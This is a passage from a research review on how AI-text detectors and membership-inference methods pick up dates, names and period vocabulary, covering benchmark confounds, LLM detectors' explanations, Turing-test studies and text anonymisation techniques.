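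For membership inference, Koike and colleagues consider a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. If x makes up k of the N training texts, then P_M(x) = k/N. They compare two cases. In the first, all N texts are a random sample of human writing. In the second, one text is a deliberate copy of x and the rest are random. Finding k copies is k / (N × P_Q(x)) times as likely in the second case as in the first, which is again P_M(x) / P_Q(x). If we would expect two copies of a text by chance and the training data contains six, the ratio is 3.

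Real models don't reproduce frequencies like this, and developers typically train them on the data only once, so other scores may do better at membership inference in practice. P_Q is also unknown, so working methods have to approximate it. In Koike and colleagues' account, Binoculars does this with a second model and DetectGPT does it with rewrites of the text. The Neighborhood membership attack has essentially the same formula as DetectGPT.

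The researchers then tested 15 methods on both tasks. For membership inference, they used five kinds of text and five sizes of the open model Pythia. For detection, they used eight kinds of text and three open generators. The methods' rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.66, or 0.78 among the ten best at membership inference. Binoculars had the best average on both tasks, although its designers built it only for detection.

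The rankings are similar, but a text's presence in the training data affects these scores much less than machine authorship can, so it is much harder to detect. With the largest Pythia model, Binoculars had a ROC-AUC of 0.61 for recognising training texts from Wikipedia and 0.55 for general web pages. When detecting machine text with access to the generator's own probabilities, it reached at least 0.995 on scientific abstracts, books, news and poetry.

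The tasks also differ in whether one group of texts is easier to compress than the other. An attack that divides a text's log-probability by its compressed size ranked tenth in membership inference but fourteenth in detection. Machine texts are more probable and easier to compress than human ones, so the division removes much of the difference between them. In membership inference, people wrote both groups of texts, and the two groups compress about equally well.

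### Benchmarks where dates give the answer

The membership benchmark in these experiments used a random split of one collection, so its two groups should have similar dates. Other benchmarks split texts by date because researchers often don't know exactly what a commercial model trained on. They treat texts from before the model's training cutoff as probable training texts ("members") and texts from after it as "non-members". WikiMIA, a widely used example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events in 2023 or later.

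Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that one can solve such benchmarks without using the model. For WikiMIA, they extracted every date in an excerpt and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. This rule found 52.3 percent of the members while wrongly including 5 percent of the non-members. The best published attack, which used the model, found 43.2 percent at the same error rate. A simple word-count classifier found 94.7 percent.

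*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with a different word-count classifier. Its ROC-AUC on WikiMIA was 0.99, and its most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

Das and colleagues studied eight benchmarks, six of which had a gap in time:

| Benchmark | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
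| WikiMIA | Events before 2017 | Events from 2023 | Members found at 5% error | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books memorised by GPT-3 | Books first published from 2023 | ROC-AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Before March 2020 | After August 2023 | ROC-AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Before July 2020 | August 2020 | ROC-AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Before March 2023 | March 2023 | Members found at 1% error | 5.9% | 10.6% |
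| arXiv, month against month | February 2023 | March 2023 | Members found at 1% error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some of these margins are very small, and the Temporal Wiki and month-against-month results are effectively ties. But a tie with a method that never uses the model does not show that an attack can recognise training data.

Das and colleagues needed only a citation rule to compare scientific papers from March 2023 with all earlier ones. They guessed "member" if a paper cited only work from before 2022, which identified 10.6 percent of the members with no errors. Some terms differed in frequency even between consecutive months. "GPT-4" and "iccvfinalcopy" were about 25 times more likely in papers from March 2023 than in those from February. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, and ICCV, a large computer-vision conference, had its submission deadline.

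Some of the difference remains even without explicit dates. Meeus and colleagues tested a benchmark of paper abstracts, which rarely mention years, and their classifier still had a ROC-AUC of 0.60. Its most useful words included "training" and "github", which had become more common in recent research.

Matching the dates of the texts may not be enough either. Another benchmark used Project Gutenberg books first published between 1850 and 1910, but volunteers had put the members online before February 2019 and the non-members later. The site's standard text had changed between the two periods, and a word-count classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.997. When Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of each book, the classifier still reached 0.89. Part of the remaining difference was that the later additions contained fewer racial slurs and old-fashioned spellings.

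When Meeus and colleagues instead split a single collection at random, word counts gave ROC-AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.55. The published attacks also did little better than chance on randomly split data. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) concludes that attacks tested on WikiMIA distinguish concepts from different periods, not members from non-members. Das and colleagues report that in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the source of the two Temporal benchmarks, attacks improved as the time gap widened.

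### Applying the results to detectors

People wrote both the older and the newer texts in Temporal Wiki, yet the best attack could tell them apart with a ROC-AUC of 0.80. Likelihood-based detectors use scores similar to those of the attacks, so they probably also give human texts from after the scoring model's cutoff more human-looking scores than older human texts. A university that tested such a detector on essays from 2015 might then overestimate how often it would wrongly flag essays about this year's news. How large this effect is for any particular detector is uncertain, because attacks and detectors use different formulas and Wikipedia pages can differ in more than date.

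The very high WikiMIA scores don't apply to machine-text detection. A page written in 2023 could not have been in the training data of a model from 2022, so dates are evidence of membership, even though they don't show what the model has memorised. In detection, dates have no fixed connection to the label, because people and machines can both write about events in 2023. Running a classifier on the suspected cue alone is still a useful check for detectors, and a later section describes how to do it.

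Likelihood-based detectors can work well even when a text contains few unfamiliar events. Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on news articles from XSum, a collection published in 2018, before any of the five generators was released. Each generator continued an article from its first 30 tokens, and its own probabilities supplied the score. The human articles would have contained few events unknown to the scoring models, yet DetectGPT's average ROC-AUC on the XSum texts was 0.97. Unfamiliar events can't explain that result, so it doesn't imply that these detectors mainly recognise dates. Such events could still change the verdict on a text about this week's news.

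## What trained classifiers and prompted models do with dates and names

Researchers have measured how both trained classifiers and prompted language models use dates and names, mostly while studying something else.

### Period vocabulary in detective novels

In *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) investigated why simple classifiers recognise machine-written fiction so well. They cut twelve detective novels from the 1920s and 1930s, six by Agatha Christie and six by Dorothy L. Sayers, into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite every excerpt, instructing it to act as an author of crime novels, keep the key details and approximate length, and change the structure. The prompt did not mention the period of the novels.

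Each rewrite covers the same part of the story as the original and keeps its names, so names reveal very little about which version is the original. The researchers also standardised the quotation marks and dashes, in case GPT-4.1 used a particular kind more often. They then trained five classifiers on word counts alone. The best, a linear classifier, labelled 98.1 percent of the test excerpts correctly, and the worst 93.1 percent.

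A linear classifier adds up a learned weight for each word in a text, so one can see exactly how much each word contributed. In this one, positive weights count towards "machine" and negative weights towards "human". To find out what the weights reflected, the researchers examined 190 words by hand. Each occurred at least 100 times per million words in one class, and at least three times as often there as in the other. If both classes are equally likely beforehand, a single such word raises the probability of the class it favours to roughly 75 percent or more.

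| Explanation | Example (original / rewrite) | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs other than dialogue verbs | thought / assumed | 50 |
| Adverbs and adjectives | beautiful / exquisite | 50 |
| Nouns | door / entrance | 33 |
| Miscellaneous rephrasing | somebody / someone | 28 |
| Dialogue verbs | said / replied | 17 |
| Grammar | I am going to / I intend to | 14 |
| Prepositions | to / toward | 5 |
| Changes in English over time | to-day / today | 4 |
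| British and American English | realise / realize | 4 |
| French phrases | mon ami / my friend | 2 |
| Colloquial short forms | 'em / them | 1 |

(Some words appear under more than one explanation.)

Suvanto and colleagues call changes in language over time "temporal drift". Christie and Sayers wrote "to-day" and "to-morrow", while GPT-4.1 wrote "today" and "tomorrow". Old-fashioned spelling is a sign of a human author here because the human texts are much older than the generator.

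The count of four words out of 190 probably understates the effect. "Exited", rare before about 1960, never occurs in the original excerpts used for training but occurs 61 times in the rewrites. That is about 81 times per million words, too rare for the list of 190, and other modern words may be missing for the same reason. Some words in the other categories may also reflect changes over time. The researchers suggest this for "cried", which GPT-4.1 often replaced with "exclaimed". "I fancy", which they count as British, also sounds dated.

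However, the classifier still does well without these words. When the researchers removed 100 frequent words with large weights, its accuracy fell from 98 to about 88 percent. Removing a few dated spellings would presumably make little difference. Prompting for a rewrite may also have inflated the number of synonyms, but preliminary experiments with other kinds of prompt suggested that the machine texts would still be easy to detect.

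The period vocabulary could matter more on other texts. Someone writing a detective story in 2026 would write "today" and might write "exited", and both words would make this classifier more likely to label the story machine-written. Its training data contained no modern human fiction, so it could not learn that people also write this way. Using the same events and characters in both versions of a text does not solve this, because the wording can still belong to different periods.

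### Names in authorship verification

Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, studied it with fan fiction, stories that borrow characters from existing books, films or games. People wrote all the stories, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors. But the classifiers were fine-tuned versions of BERT, which many detectors also use.

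A character's name identifies the fictional world, or "fandom", of a story. A classifier that sees an author's stories during training could learn which fandoms that author writes about while learning little about the author's style. To test for this, the researchers divided the stories into training and test sets in five ways. BERT's overall score, an average of four measures including ROC-AUC, was 95.6 out of 100 on the easiest split, where the test set's authors and fandoms also appeared in training, and 88.7 on the hardest, where both were new.

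The researchers then used Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each word contributed to a neural network's output. In their examples from the easiest version, names such as "serena" and "russell" were among the most important words. Names mattered less when BERT had trained on a version with new fandoms in the validation and test sets.

A few examples can't show how often this happens, so the researchers also replaced each name in the training data with its type, turning "Wolverine" into "person", and retrained the classifiers on a smaller set of stories. Besides BERT, they tested Character BERT, which builds its representation of a word from its letters. The table gives the overall scores.

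| Classifier | Test texts | Trained with names | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fan fiction with new authors and fandoms | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| Character BERT | Fan fiction with new authors and fandoms | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| BERT | Reddit posts about the darknet | 67.0 | 72.6 |

The improvement on fan fiction was small and uneven. Character BERT's F1 score, which depends on the threshold between the two labels, rose from 54.1 to 75.2, but its ROC-AUC fell from 89.0 to 84.4. Training without names therefore seems to have improved its decisions at the threshold in use but made it worse at ranking the pairs of texts.

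The result on Reddit is more convincing because all four measures improved. The Reddit texts were much shorter than the stories and dealt with different subjects, so whatever BERT had learned about fictional characters was of little use. Without names, it apparently learned more about how people write.

A detector trained on news from 2026 and articles by a generator with a 2024 cutoff could also learn to tell them apart by the names they contain, because names often show when an article is set. The results of Brad and colleagues make it plausible that a fine-tuned detector would use those names and therefore do worse on other collections. However, the researchers replaced all types of names together, so we can't tell from their scores how much any one type mattered.

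### Dates in a language model's explanations

Desai and colleagues provide more direct evidence about detectors from experiments with general language models. They prompted the models to judge whether a person or an AI model wrote the prose of each text, and which of the two came up with the ideas. For each verdict, the detector estimated AI's share on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as AI. The detector also had to list its observations, quote the text and name the factor that decided each verdict.

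In 9.5 percent of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text to be older than language models. This is a good argument if the text is that old, but it can fail if a model later rewrote or polished a person's original, because the old dates may remain. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, Opus 5.5's accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3 to 35.4 percent when it made this argument.

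The dates may have misled Opus 5.5, or it may be more likely to mention an old date when it has already decided, for other reasons, that a person wrote the text. Suppose it judges 100 texts with AI prose and gets 20 wrong for reasons unrelated to dates. If it mentions the date in 11 of the 20 wrong explanations and six of the 80 correct ones, its accuracy when it mentions a date is 6/17, or 35 percent, even though the dates had no effect on its verdicts.

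The amount of editing could also contribute. One of the datasets includes texts in which a model changed a median of only 2 percent of the words, and the benchmark still counts their prose as AI-written. Such a text is almost entirely in human wording and probably keeps most of its original dates, so Opus 5.5 might be more likely both to mention a date and to get the verdict wrong on these texts, without the mention causing the error.

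### Replacing every year with 2026

Changing the dates is a better way to test whether they affect the verdicts. From a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues took the 190 that mentioned a year. Of these, 76 were fully human, 40 were fully AI, and 74 had human ideas and AI prose. They replaced every year with 2026, except in web addresses and preprint identification numbers, and gave each detector both versions. They also ran the unchanged documents twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

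The table shows how many of the 190 verdicts changed.

| Detector | Ideas, years replaced | Ideas, same text again | Prose, years replaced | Prose, same text again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

For the first three detectors, replacing the years made no more difference than running the same text again. This is evidence that Opus 5.5 often mentions dates it doesn't need to reach its verdict. If it made the date argument at the same 9.5 percent rate for the 229 fully human texts in the sample, it would have done so for about 22 of them. Yet across all 190 documents, only two of its verdicts on ideas and one on prose switched to AI after the researchers replaced the years.

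The experiment also gives little support to the idea that old years led Opus 5.5 to mistake AI prose for human writing. If they had, replacing them should have helped it recognise more AI prose. It got 18 of the 190 verdicts on prose wrong with the original years, and replacing the years switched only one verdict to AI, which could have corrected at most one of those errors.

However, the experiment changed only the years. If the year in "In March 2021, a container ship blocked the Suez Canal" is changed to 2026, a detector with information about the event can still date the text to 2021. Strong models have information about more events than weak ones, so they may be better at dating a text without the years. Their verdicts could therefore stay stable even if they rely heavily on names and events.

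Replacing one year with another also leaves the text just as specific. Desai and colleagues found that detectors often cite precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas, and "2026" is as precise as "2016". If a detector treats any exact year as a sign of a human author, the replacement won't reveal that.

The table could also have missed smaller effects. If a detector's estimate of AI's share rose from 0.1 to 0.4, its verdict would still be "human". The safest conclusion is that these three models' final verdicts rarely depended on the years stated in the text.

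DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, behaved differently. On ideas, 29 verdicts switched to AI and one switched to human. Nearly all of these changes were mistakes, and its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 69.5 percent. On prose, 18 verdicts switched to AI and four to human, but accuracy rose slightly, from 68.9 to 71.6 percent. AI had written the prose of 114 of the 190 documents, so answering "AI" more often could correct some earlier mistakes.

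DeepSeek may have used the old years as evidence of a human author, which the replacement removed. But the replacement also introduced errors. A history essay would now date the French Revolution to 2026, and a career "from 2009 to 2017" would run "from 2026 to 2026". DeepSeek may have classed such errors as a language model's fabrications, which would fit the larger effect on ideas than on prose. Testing another version, with years that are wrong but still old, could separate these explanations.

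### News and stories from after the cutoffs

Genuinely recent texts don't contain these artificial errors. The 1,000 articles that Desai and colleagues gave to five detectors were US news and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026. Pangram 4.1, the standard of comparison, classified 812 of them as human and 188 as AI.

The table compares the results for three of the detectors with their false-positive rates on English benchmark texts.

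| Detector | Human benchmark texts flagged | New "human" articles flagged | New "AI" articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 0.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 3.4% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 20.6% | 75.0% |

DeepSeek flagged about 167 of the 812 articles that Pangram classified as human. Most of these flags are probably mistakes, because Carbon flagged only about four of the 812, and Claude Fable 5.2, which found 95.2 percent of the "AI" articles, flagged about 15. Some of the 167 could still be machine-written articles that Pangram missed.

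This fits the previous experiment, in which DeepSeek was more likely to answer "AI" when a text appeared to be from 2026. DeepSeek may also have mistaken news from after its training cutoff for something a model had made up. Unfamiliar events would then make a text look more machine-written to DeepSeek, whereas they make it look more human to a likelihood-based detector. Other differences could also explain the result, since the benchmark covers many kinds of writing besides news and the researchers gave DeepSeek a higher reasoning setting for the news articles.

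By contrast, Opus 5.5 and Carbon flagged only 77 to 78 percent of the articles that Pangram classified as AI, although they recognised AI prose in over 97 percent of the fully AI benchmark texts. Many of the articles probably used facts that a person had gathered, and the two detectors recognised AI prose in only 81 to 82 percent of the benchmark texts that paired it with human ideas. This is a simpler explanation for the missed articles than recent details making them look human, though that is also possible.

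The researchers also tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories written after both models' training cutoffs. People wrote 50 of these in October 2026 and another 50 from a model's ideas. Opus 5.5 and Sol wrote the other 100, based on human stories.

| Detector | Prose, new stories | Prose, benchmark fiction | Ideas, new stories | Ideas, benchmark fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.7% | 99.2% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
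| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 98.1% | 87.1% | 90.5% |

The authorship of these stories is more certain than that of the news articles, and accuracy was almost as high as on older fiction. The detectors can evidently recognise a human author even when a story doesn't predate language models. But a short story may contain no datable details, so this result is less informative about news.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

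Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 for every major feature of a text, which may be why it mentioned dates that did not affect its verdict. For example, a text from 2015 may contain an old date, a personal anecdote and several unusual turns of phrase. If the anecdote and phrasing are enough to identify a human author, the explanation can still include the date.

An explanation can still influence a verdict, because the detector writes the explanation first. When the researchers added instructions for structured reasoning to their prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol, the model's accuracy on texts with human ideas and AI prose rose from 84.2 to 94.8 percent for the ideas but barely changed for the prose, going from 74.9 to 73.7 percent. Writing down the evidence seems to have helped it judge ideas but not prose. However, current models often reason internally before they answer, so a detector may already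 have reached its verdict before it starts the explanation.

Different detectors also give different reasons for the same verdict. Desai and colleagues compared explanations by Opus 5.5 and Sol for 2,854 documents. The two models agreed on who wrote the prose 97 percent of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on the evidence they listed and 0.63 on the factors they called decisive, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means complete agreement. Opus 5.5 itself matched up the reasons, and two people checked a small sample of its work. The two models may rely on different evidence, or most texts may contain several sufficient clues, making it fairly arbitrary which one a model calls decisive.

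The linear classifier of Suvanto and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because the weight of each word is part of the calculation. The researchers still had to work out by hand why a word was more common in one class than in the other. For a neural network, changing the text or the training data, as Brad and colleagues did when they replaced the names, is more reliable than reading an explanation.

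A detector's explanation may not reflect the evidence behind its verdict, which matters when someone uses the explanation to defend or challenge that verdict. Suppose a detector labels a student's essay human-written, with the explanation that it mentions 2019 and therefore "predates chatbots". The argument is bad, since anyone can ask a chatbot to write about 2019, but the verdict may rest on better evidence. A detector can also rely on a date that its explanation never mentions.

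### Human judges

People can also use temporal cues, but they don't always notice them. Suvanto and colleagues showed 119 people five pairs of texts from their test set, each an original excerpt and its rewrite. They had 90 seconds to decide which was machine-written and could not use the internet. They got 297 of 595 answers right, or 49.9 percent, about what guessing would produce. Most participants were not native English speakers, and five short pairs may not have included any obviously dated words. Even so, the linear classifier did far better on excerpts from the same collection.

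In a Turing test, a human judge chats with an unseen partner to decide whether it is a person or a machine, and can ask about recent events instead of waiting for the partner to mention them. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran such a test online with almost 2,000 participants. Some judges asked about the time or current events, knowing that a language model might have no live connection to the world. Jones and Bergen list this among the effective strategies.

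Jones and Bergen followed this with a randomised experiment in which 402 judges held five-minute conversations, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Judges who asked about current events were again more accurate than average. The researchers point out that this was only a correlation, as they did not assign judges to ask particular questions. Only 10 percent of the reasons judges gave concerned knowledge or reasoning, such as a partner who knew too much or too little, while 43 percent concerned spelling, tone and other aspects of language.

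In both studies, the researchers put news from after the training cutoff into the models' prompts. The 2024 prompt included the current time, the score of that February's Super Bowl, the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the top three songs in the US charts. GPT-4 could therefore correctly tell a judge who had won the Super Bowl. Judges in the 2024 study judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 percent of its conversations and real people to be human in 67 percent of theirs. We can't tell how much the news helped, because the researchers did not test GPT-4 without it.

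In a later experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges talked to a person and a model at the same time. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) reports that the judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the actual person when the model's prompt gave it a suitable persona.

Questions about the news can also mislead a judge when the partner is a person who doesn't follow it. But the judge can ask about something else, while a detector has to work with whatever dates and events the author included.

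## How names, dates and events are removed from a text

Researchers can try to stop a detector from relying on dates and names by anonymising the texts before they train or test it. Anonymisation software usually works in up to four steps. It finds names and time expressions, links those that refer to the same thing, replaces them, and checks whether the result still gives anything away. This invented news report contains several temporal markers:

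> On Thursday 12 March 2026, Mayor Elena Varga reopened the Harrow Street bridge in Northport, fourteen months after Storm Corwen destroyed it. The repair cost £38 million. Varga, who took office in 2024, said the city's AI assistant would handle refunds for the new £4 toll. Tom Ellery, who runs a bakery beside the bridge, said his sales had halved since January last year. "I nearly closed," he said. The mayor promised a second bridge before the 2028 election.

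### Finding and linking the details

The first step usually relies on named-entity recognition, in which a trained model marks each name, place, organisation or date and gives it a type. Many tools add pattern-matching rules for details with a regular form, such as email addresses. A common set of 18 types comes from OntoNotes, a collection of hand-labelled texts, and includes people, places, organisations, products, named events, dates and amounts of money. In the bridge report, a good system would find "Elena Varga", "Storm Corwen", "12 March 2026" and "January last year". It would probably ignore "AI assistant", which suggests that the report is recent but is not a name.

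Textwash, a free anonymisation program, also looks for occupations, so it might replace "Mayor" as well as "Elena Varga". It has a catch-all category for other identifying details. In *Textwash*, Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes (2022) describe building the program by fine-tuning BERT on 3,717 emails, Wikipedia biographies and other English texts, in which two experts had labelled every sensitive word or phrase.

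The second step is to link the mentions. "Elena Varga", "Varga" and "the mayor" refer to the same person, but a program that matches only identical strings will treat them as unrelated. A reader of the anonymised report then can't tell that the person who reopened the bridge also announced the refunds. Coreference resolution, the full form of linking, also covers descriptions and pronouns, but many tools leave it out.

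### Choosing a replacement

| Method | Example from the bridge report | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "On, reopened the bridge" | The other words | Grammar, and who did what |
| Typed placeholder | "On [DATE], Mayor [PERSON]" | The kind and number of details | The details themselves |
| Consistent pseudonym | "Mayor Ruth Calder" | Natural sentences and links between mentions | What readers know about the real person |
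| Generalisation | "the head of a city government" | The rough meaning | Precision |
| Date shift | "Thursday 14 March 2019" | The order of events and the time between them | Links to events outside the text |
| Rewriting by a language model | "A mayor has reopened a bridge" | The main points | The author's wording |

Placeholders are the most common choice. If they are numbered, they also show which mentions belong together:

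> On [DATE_1], Mayor [PERSON_1] reopened the [FACILITY_1] in [PLACE_1], [DATE_2] after [EVENT_1] destroyed it. The repair cost [MONEY_1]. [PERSON_1], who took office in [DATE_3], said that the city's AI assistant would handle refunds for the new [MONEY_2] toll. [PERSON_2], who runs a bakery beside the bridge, said that his sales had halved since [DATE_4]. "I nearly closed," he said. The mayor promised a second bridge before the [DATE_5] election.

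The story is still clear, and most of the writer's phrasing remains. The number of dates and names is also unchanged, so an article full of specific details still looks different from a vague one.

In *Cloaked Classifiers*, Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues (2024) compared several replacement methods on social-media posts about radicalisation. They trained classifiers on each version of the posts to judge how strongly a post called for action, then tested them on the original posts. In English, the F1 score was 64.6 out of 100 after training on the original posts, 64.8 with hand-picked pseudonyms, 63.5 with numbered placeholders, 60.8 with deletion and 59.9 with unnumbered typed placeholders. Repeated runs of the same method varied by about one to three points, and the methods ranked differently in French, so this is only weak evidence that pseudonyms work best.

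Riabi and colleagues chose their pseudonyms by hand, which is slow, but automatic systems can choose badly. In a film review reproduced in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023), one renamed the actress Natassia Malthe "Boeing Gap". *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes swapping names between the texts in a collection, to stop people from working out a document's metadata (the information recorded about it) from an unusual combination of names. If researchers swapped names between human and machine texts, a name would no longer be a reliable sign of either, but many sentences would become false.

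Generalisation keeps more meaning than a placeholder, but it can also reveal the period when a text was written. Changing the date of the bridge report to "the mid-2020s" hides the exact year but still distinguishes the report from anything written in 2019.

### Shifting dates

A date shift moves every date in a text by the same interval. Moving the bridge report back by exactly 365 weeks, or almost seven years, preserves the days of the week:

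> On Thursday 14 March 2019, Mayor Elena Varga reopened the Harrow Street bridge in Northport, fourteen months after Storm Corwen destroyed it. The repair cost £38 million. Varga, who took office in 2017, said that the city's AI assistant would handle refunds for the new £4 toll. Tom Ellery, who runs a bakery beside the bridge, said that his sales had halved since January last year. "I nearly closed," he said. The mayor promised a second bridge before the 2021 election.

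The dates are still consistent with each other but no longer match real events. Anyone who looked up Varga's term of office would find the discrepancy, and an AI assistant that handles toll refunds would be surprising in 2019.

Hospitals and medical researchers use this method because the time between two events often matters more than the date. For *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, researchers shifted each patient's records by a different random amount, to some time between 2100 and 2200, but kept the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season. As a result, the records no longer show which patients were in hospital at the same time. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* points out that nobody can then study how a queue of patients on one busy day delayed their care.

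Shifting every date in a collection by the same amount preserves any gap in years between the human and machine texts, so a detector can still use it. Suppose the human articles are from 2026 and the machine articles are about 2024. Moving everything back seven years gives human articles from 2019 and machine articles about 2017, which are still two years apart. To prevent this, researchers would need to choose a separate shift for each text or shift one class to match the other.

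### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can remove details and rephrase what is left. It might turn the bridge report into something like this:

> A mayor has reopened a city bridge more than a year after a storm destroyed it. The repairs cost tens of millions. Drivers will pay a small toll, and an automated service will process any refunds. A nearby shopkeeper said he lost half of his sales during the closure and nearly shut down. The mayor, who took office a few years ago, also promised to build another bridge before the next election.

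Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, tested a method of this kind on transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with analysts. Finance researchers anonymise such texts so that a language model cannot predict a company's future by recalling what actually happened. The method includes the fourth step, a check:

1. GPT-4o-mini replaces identifying details with placeholders.
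2. A separate model call tries to name the company and the date of the call.
3. If it gets either right, GPT-4o-mini paraphrases the text.
4. The check runs again. If the text fails, a new round begins with instructions to hide more.

The process stops after three rounds, even if the last version fails. In one transcript, it replaced the name of the US financial regulator with "the regulatory body" and "Please note" with "Please be aware".

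Changes like "Please be aware" do little harm in finance, but they are a serious problem for detection. A human article rewritten by a language model contains the model's wording, so the label "human" is no longer accurate. Even the simple word-count classifier of Suvanto and colleagues could easily tell GPT-4.1's rewrites from the original novels. Having one model rewrite both classes would remove much of the difference in style that a detector is supposed to find.

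### Measuring how much a tool finds

Recall is the share of human-labelled details that a tool also finds. Textwash had a recall of 95 percent for words in dates, 91 percent for surnames, 79 percent for organisations and 65 percent for occupations. These figures count a word as missed if Textwash gave it the wrong type, even though Textwash still replaces it. Kleinberg and colleagues' detailed results imply that Textwash left only about 5 percent of all sensitive words untouched.

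A tool with high recall can still miss a cue in many texts, and one remaining "2026" may be enough to date an article. If a tool has a 95 percent chance of catching each date, independently of the others, it will catch all ten dates in an article only about 60 percent of the time.

Recall also weights every detail equally. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, object that a tool can score well by removing harmless details, such as a person's gender, while missing a date of birth. The same problem arises when hiding a text's date. A tool that removes nine mentions of "Monday" but misses one year has a recall of 90 percent, even though that year can still reveal when the text was written.

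### Measuring what later analysis loses

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether anonymised texts were still useful by training a RoBERTa classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy was 92.8 percent with the original reviews and 92.0 percent when both the training and test reviews were anonymised. This is an easy test, because a review's verdict rarely depends on names.

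In *TAU-EVAL*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2025) used seven tasks and a harder set-up. They trained classifiers on original texts and tested them on anonymised ones, as when someone anonymises a text before sending it to an existing classifier. They compared Microsoft's Presidio, which relies on named-entity recognition, with eight language models. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

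| Anonymiser | Identifying details masked | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.2 | 98.5 |
| Presidio | 66.4 | 95.1 | 97.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 98.7 | 95.5 | 88.9 |
| Gemini-flash-1.5 | 98.4 | 94.8 | 77.1 |

Qwen and Gemini masked similar shares of the details, but the fake-news classifier's accuracy fell by less than 4 points with Qwen and by more than 21 with Gemini. The classifier may have done worse because it relied on names and dates, but Gemini probably changed something else as well, such as the style or structure of the articles. Loiseau and colleagues measured masking on a separate set of synthetic texts, so the shares may have been different for news. General measures of how similar the anonymised text is to the original did not reliably predict the loss on a particular task.

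Wu and colleagues found that anonymising transcripts made a model's estimates less informative even when the task had nothing to do with a company's identity. They had GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls and estimate the risk of a credit-rating downgrade. All the calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. When the model read the original transcripts, a one-standard-deviation increase in its estimate was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of a real downgrade. The difference fell to 4.7 points with placeholders and 4.9 with the rewriting method.

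Part of the loss occurred because the model cited different evidence, but Wu and colleagues attribute almost 60 percent of it to cases where the model cited the same passage and judged it differently. For example, a plan to lay off 10,000 workers may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, and the model can't tell which kind of company it is reading about when placeholders hide the company's identity.

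Placeholders also affect likelihood-based detectors directly. Kleinberg and colleagues used an early GPT model and found that anonymisation raised the average perplexity of a set of short biographies from about 67 to about 145. An increase this large would push texts towards the human label, so a threshold chosen for ordinary text would probably no longer work.

A detector may score lower after anonymisation because it can no longer use dates, which is the intended effect, or because anonymisation has damaged real evidence about style.

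### Attempts to recover the original

The most direct test of anonymisation is a motivated-intruder test, in which people try to identify the subject of a text using whatever they know or can find out. Kleinberg and colleagues had 401 people write short descriptions of a very famous person, a little-known person with a Wikipedia page, and a fictitious person. After Textwash anonymised the descriptions, another 366 people tried to name the subjects.

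Participants who read texts anonymised with Textwash identified 18.3 percent of the famous people, 2.0 percent of the little-known ones and 1.0 percent of the fictitious ones. Nobody could look up a fictitious person, so those identifications must have come from names that Textwash missed. In a second study with 20 famous people, the rate was 26.4 percent.

The successful intruders mostly used details that were not names. Textwash had removed James Bond and the film titles from a description of Daniel Craig, but kept the statement that he was a film actor who had confirmed that a certain film would be his last in a series. One description of Ed Sheeran still named his birthplace, Halifax, but nobody identified him. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for simple statistics to show which texts were at risk. The identified texts had lost slightly less of their content, 21.5 percent compared with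 22.9 percent for the others, and did not differ significantly in perplexity or in how common their words were.

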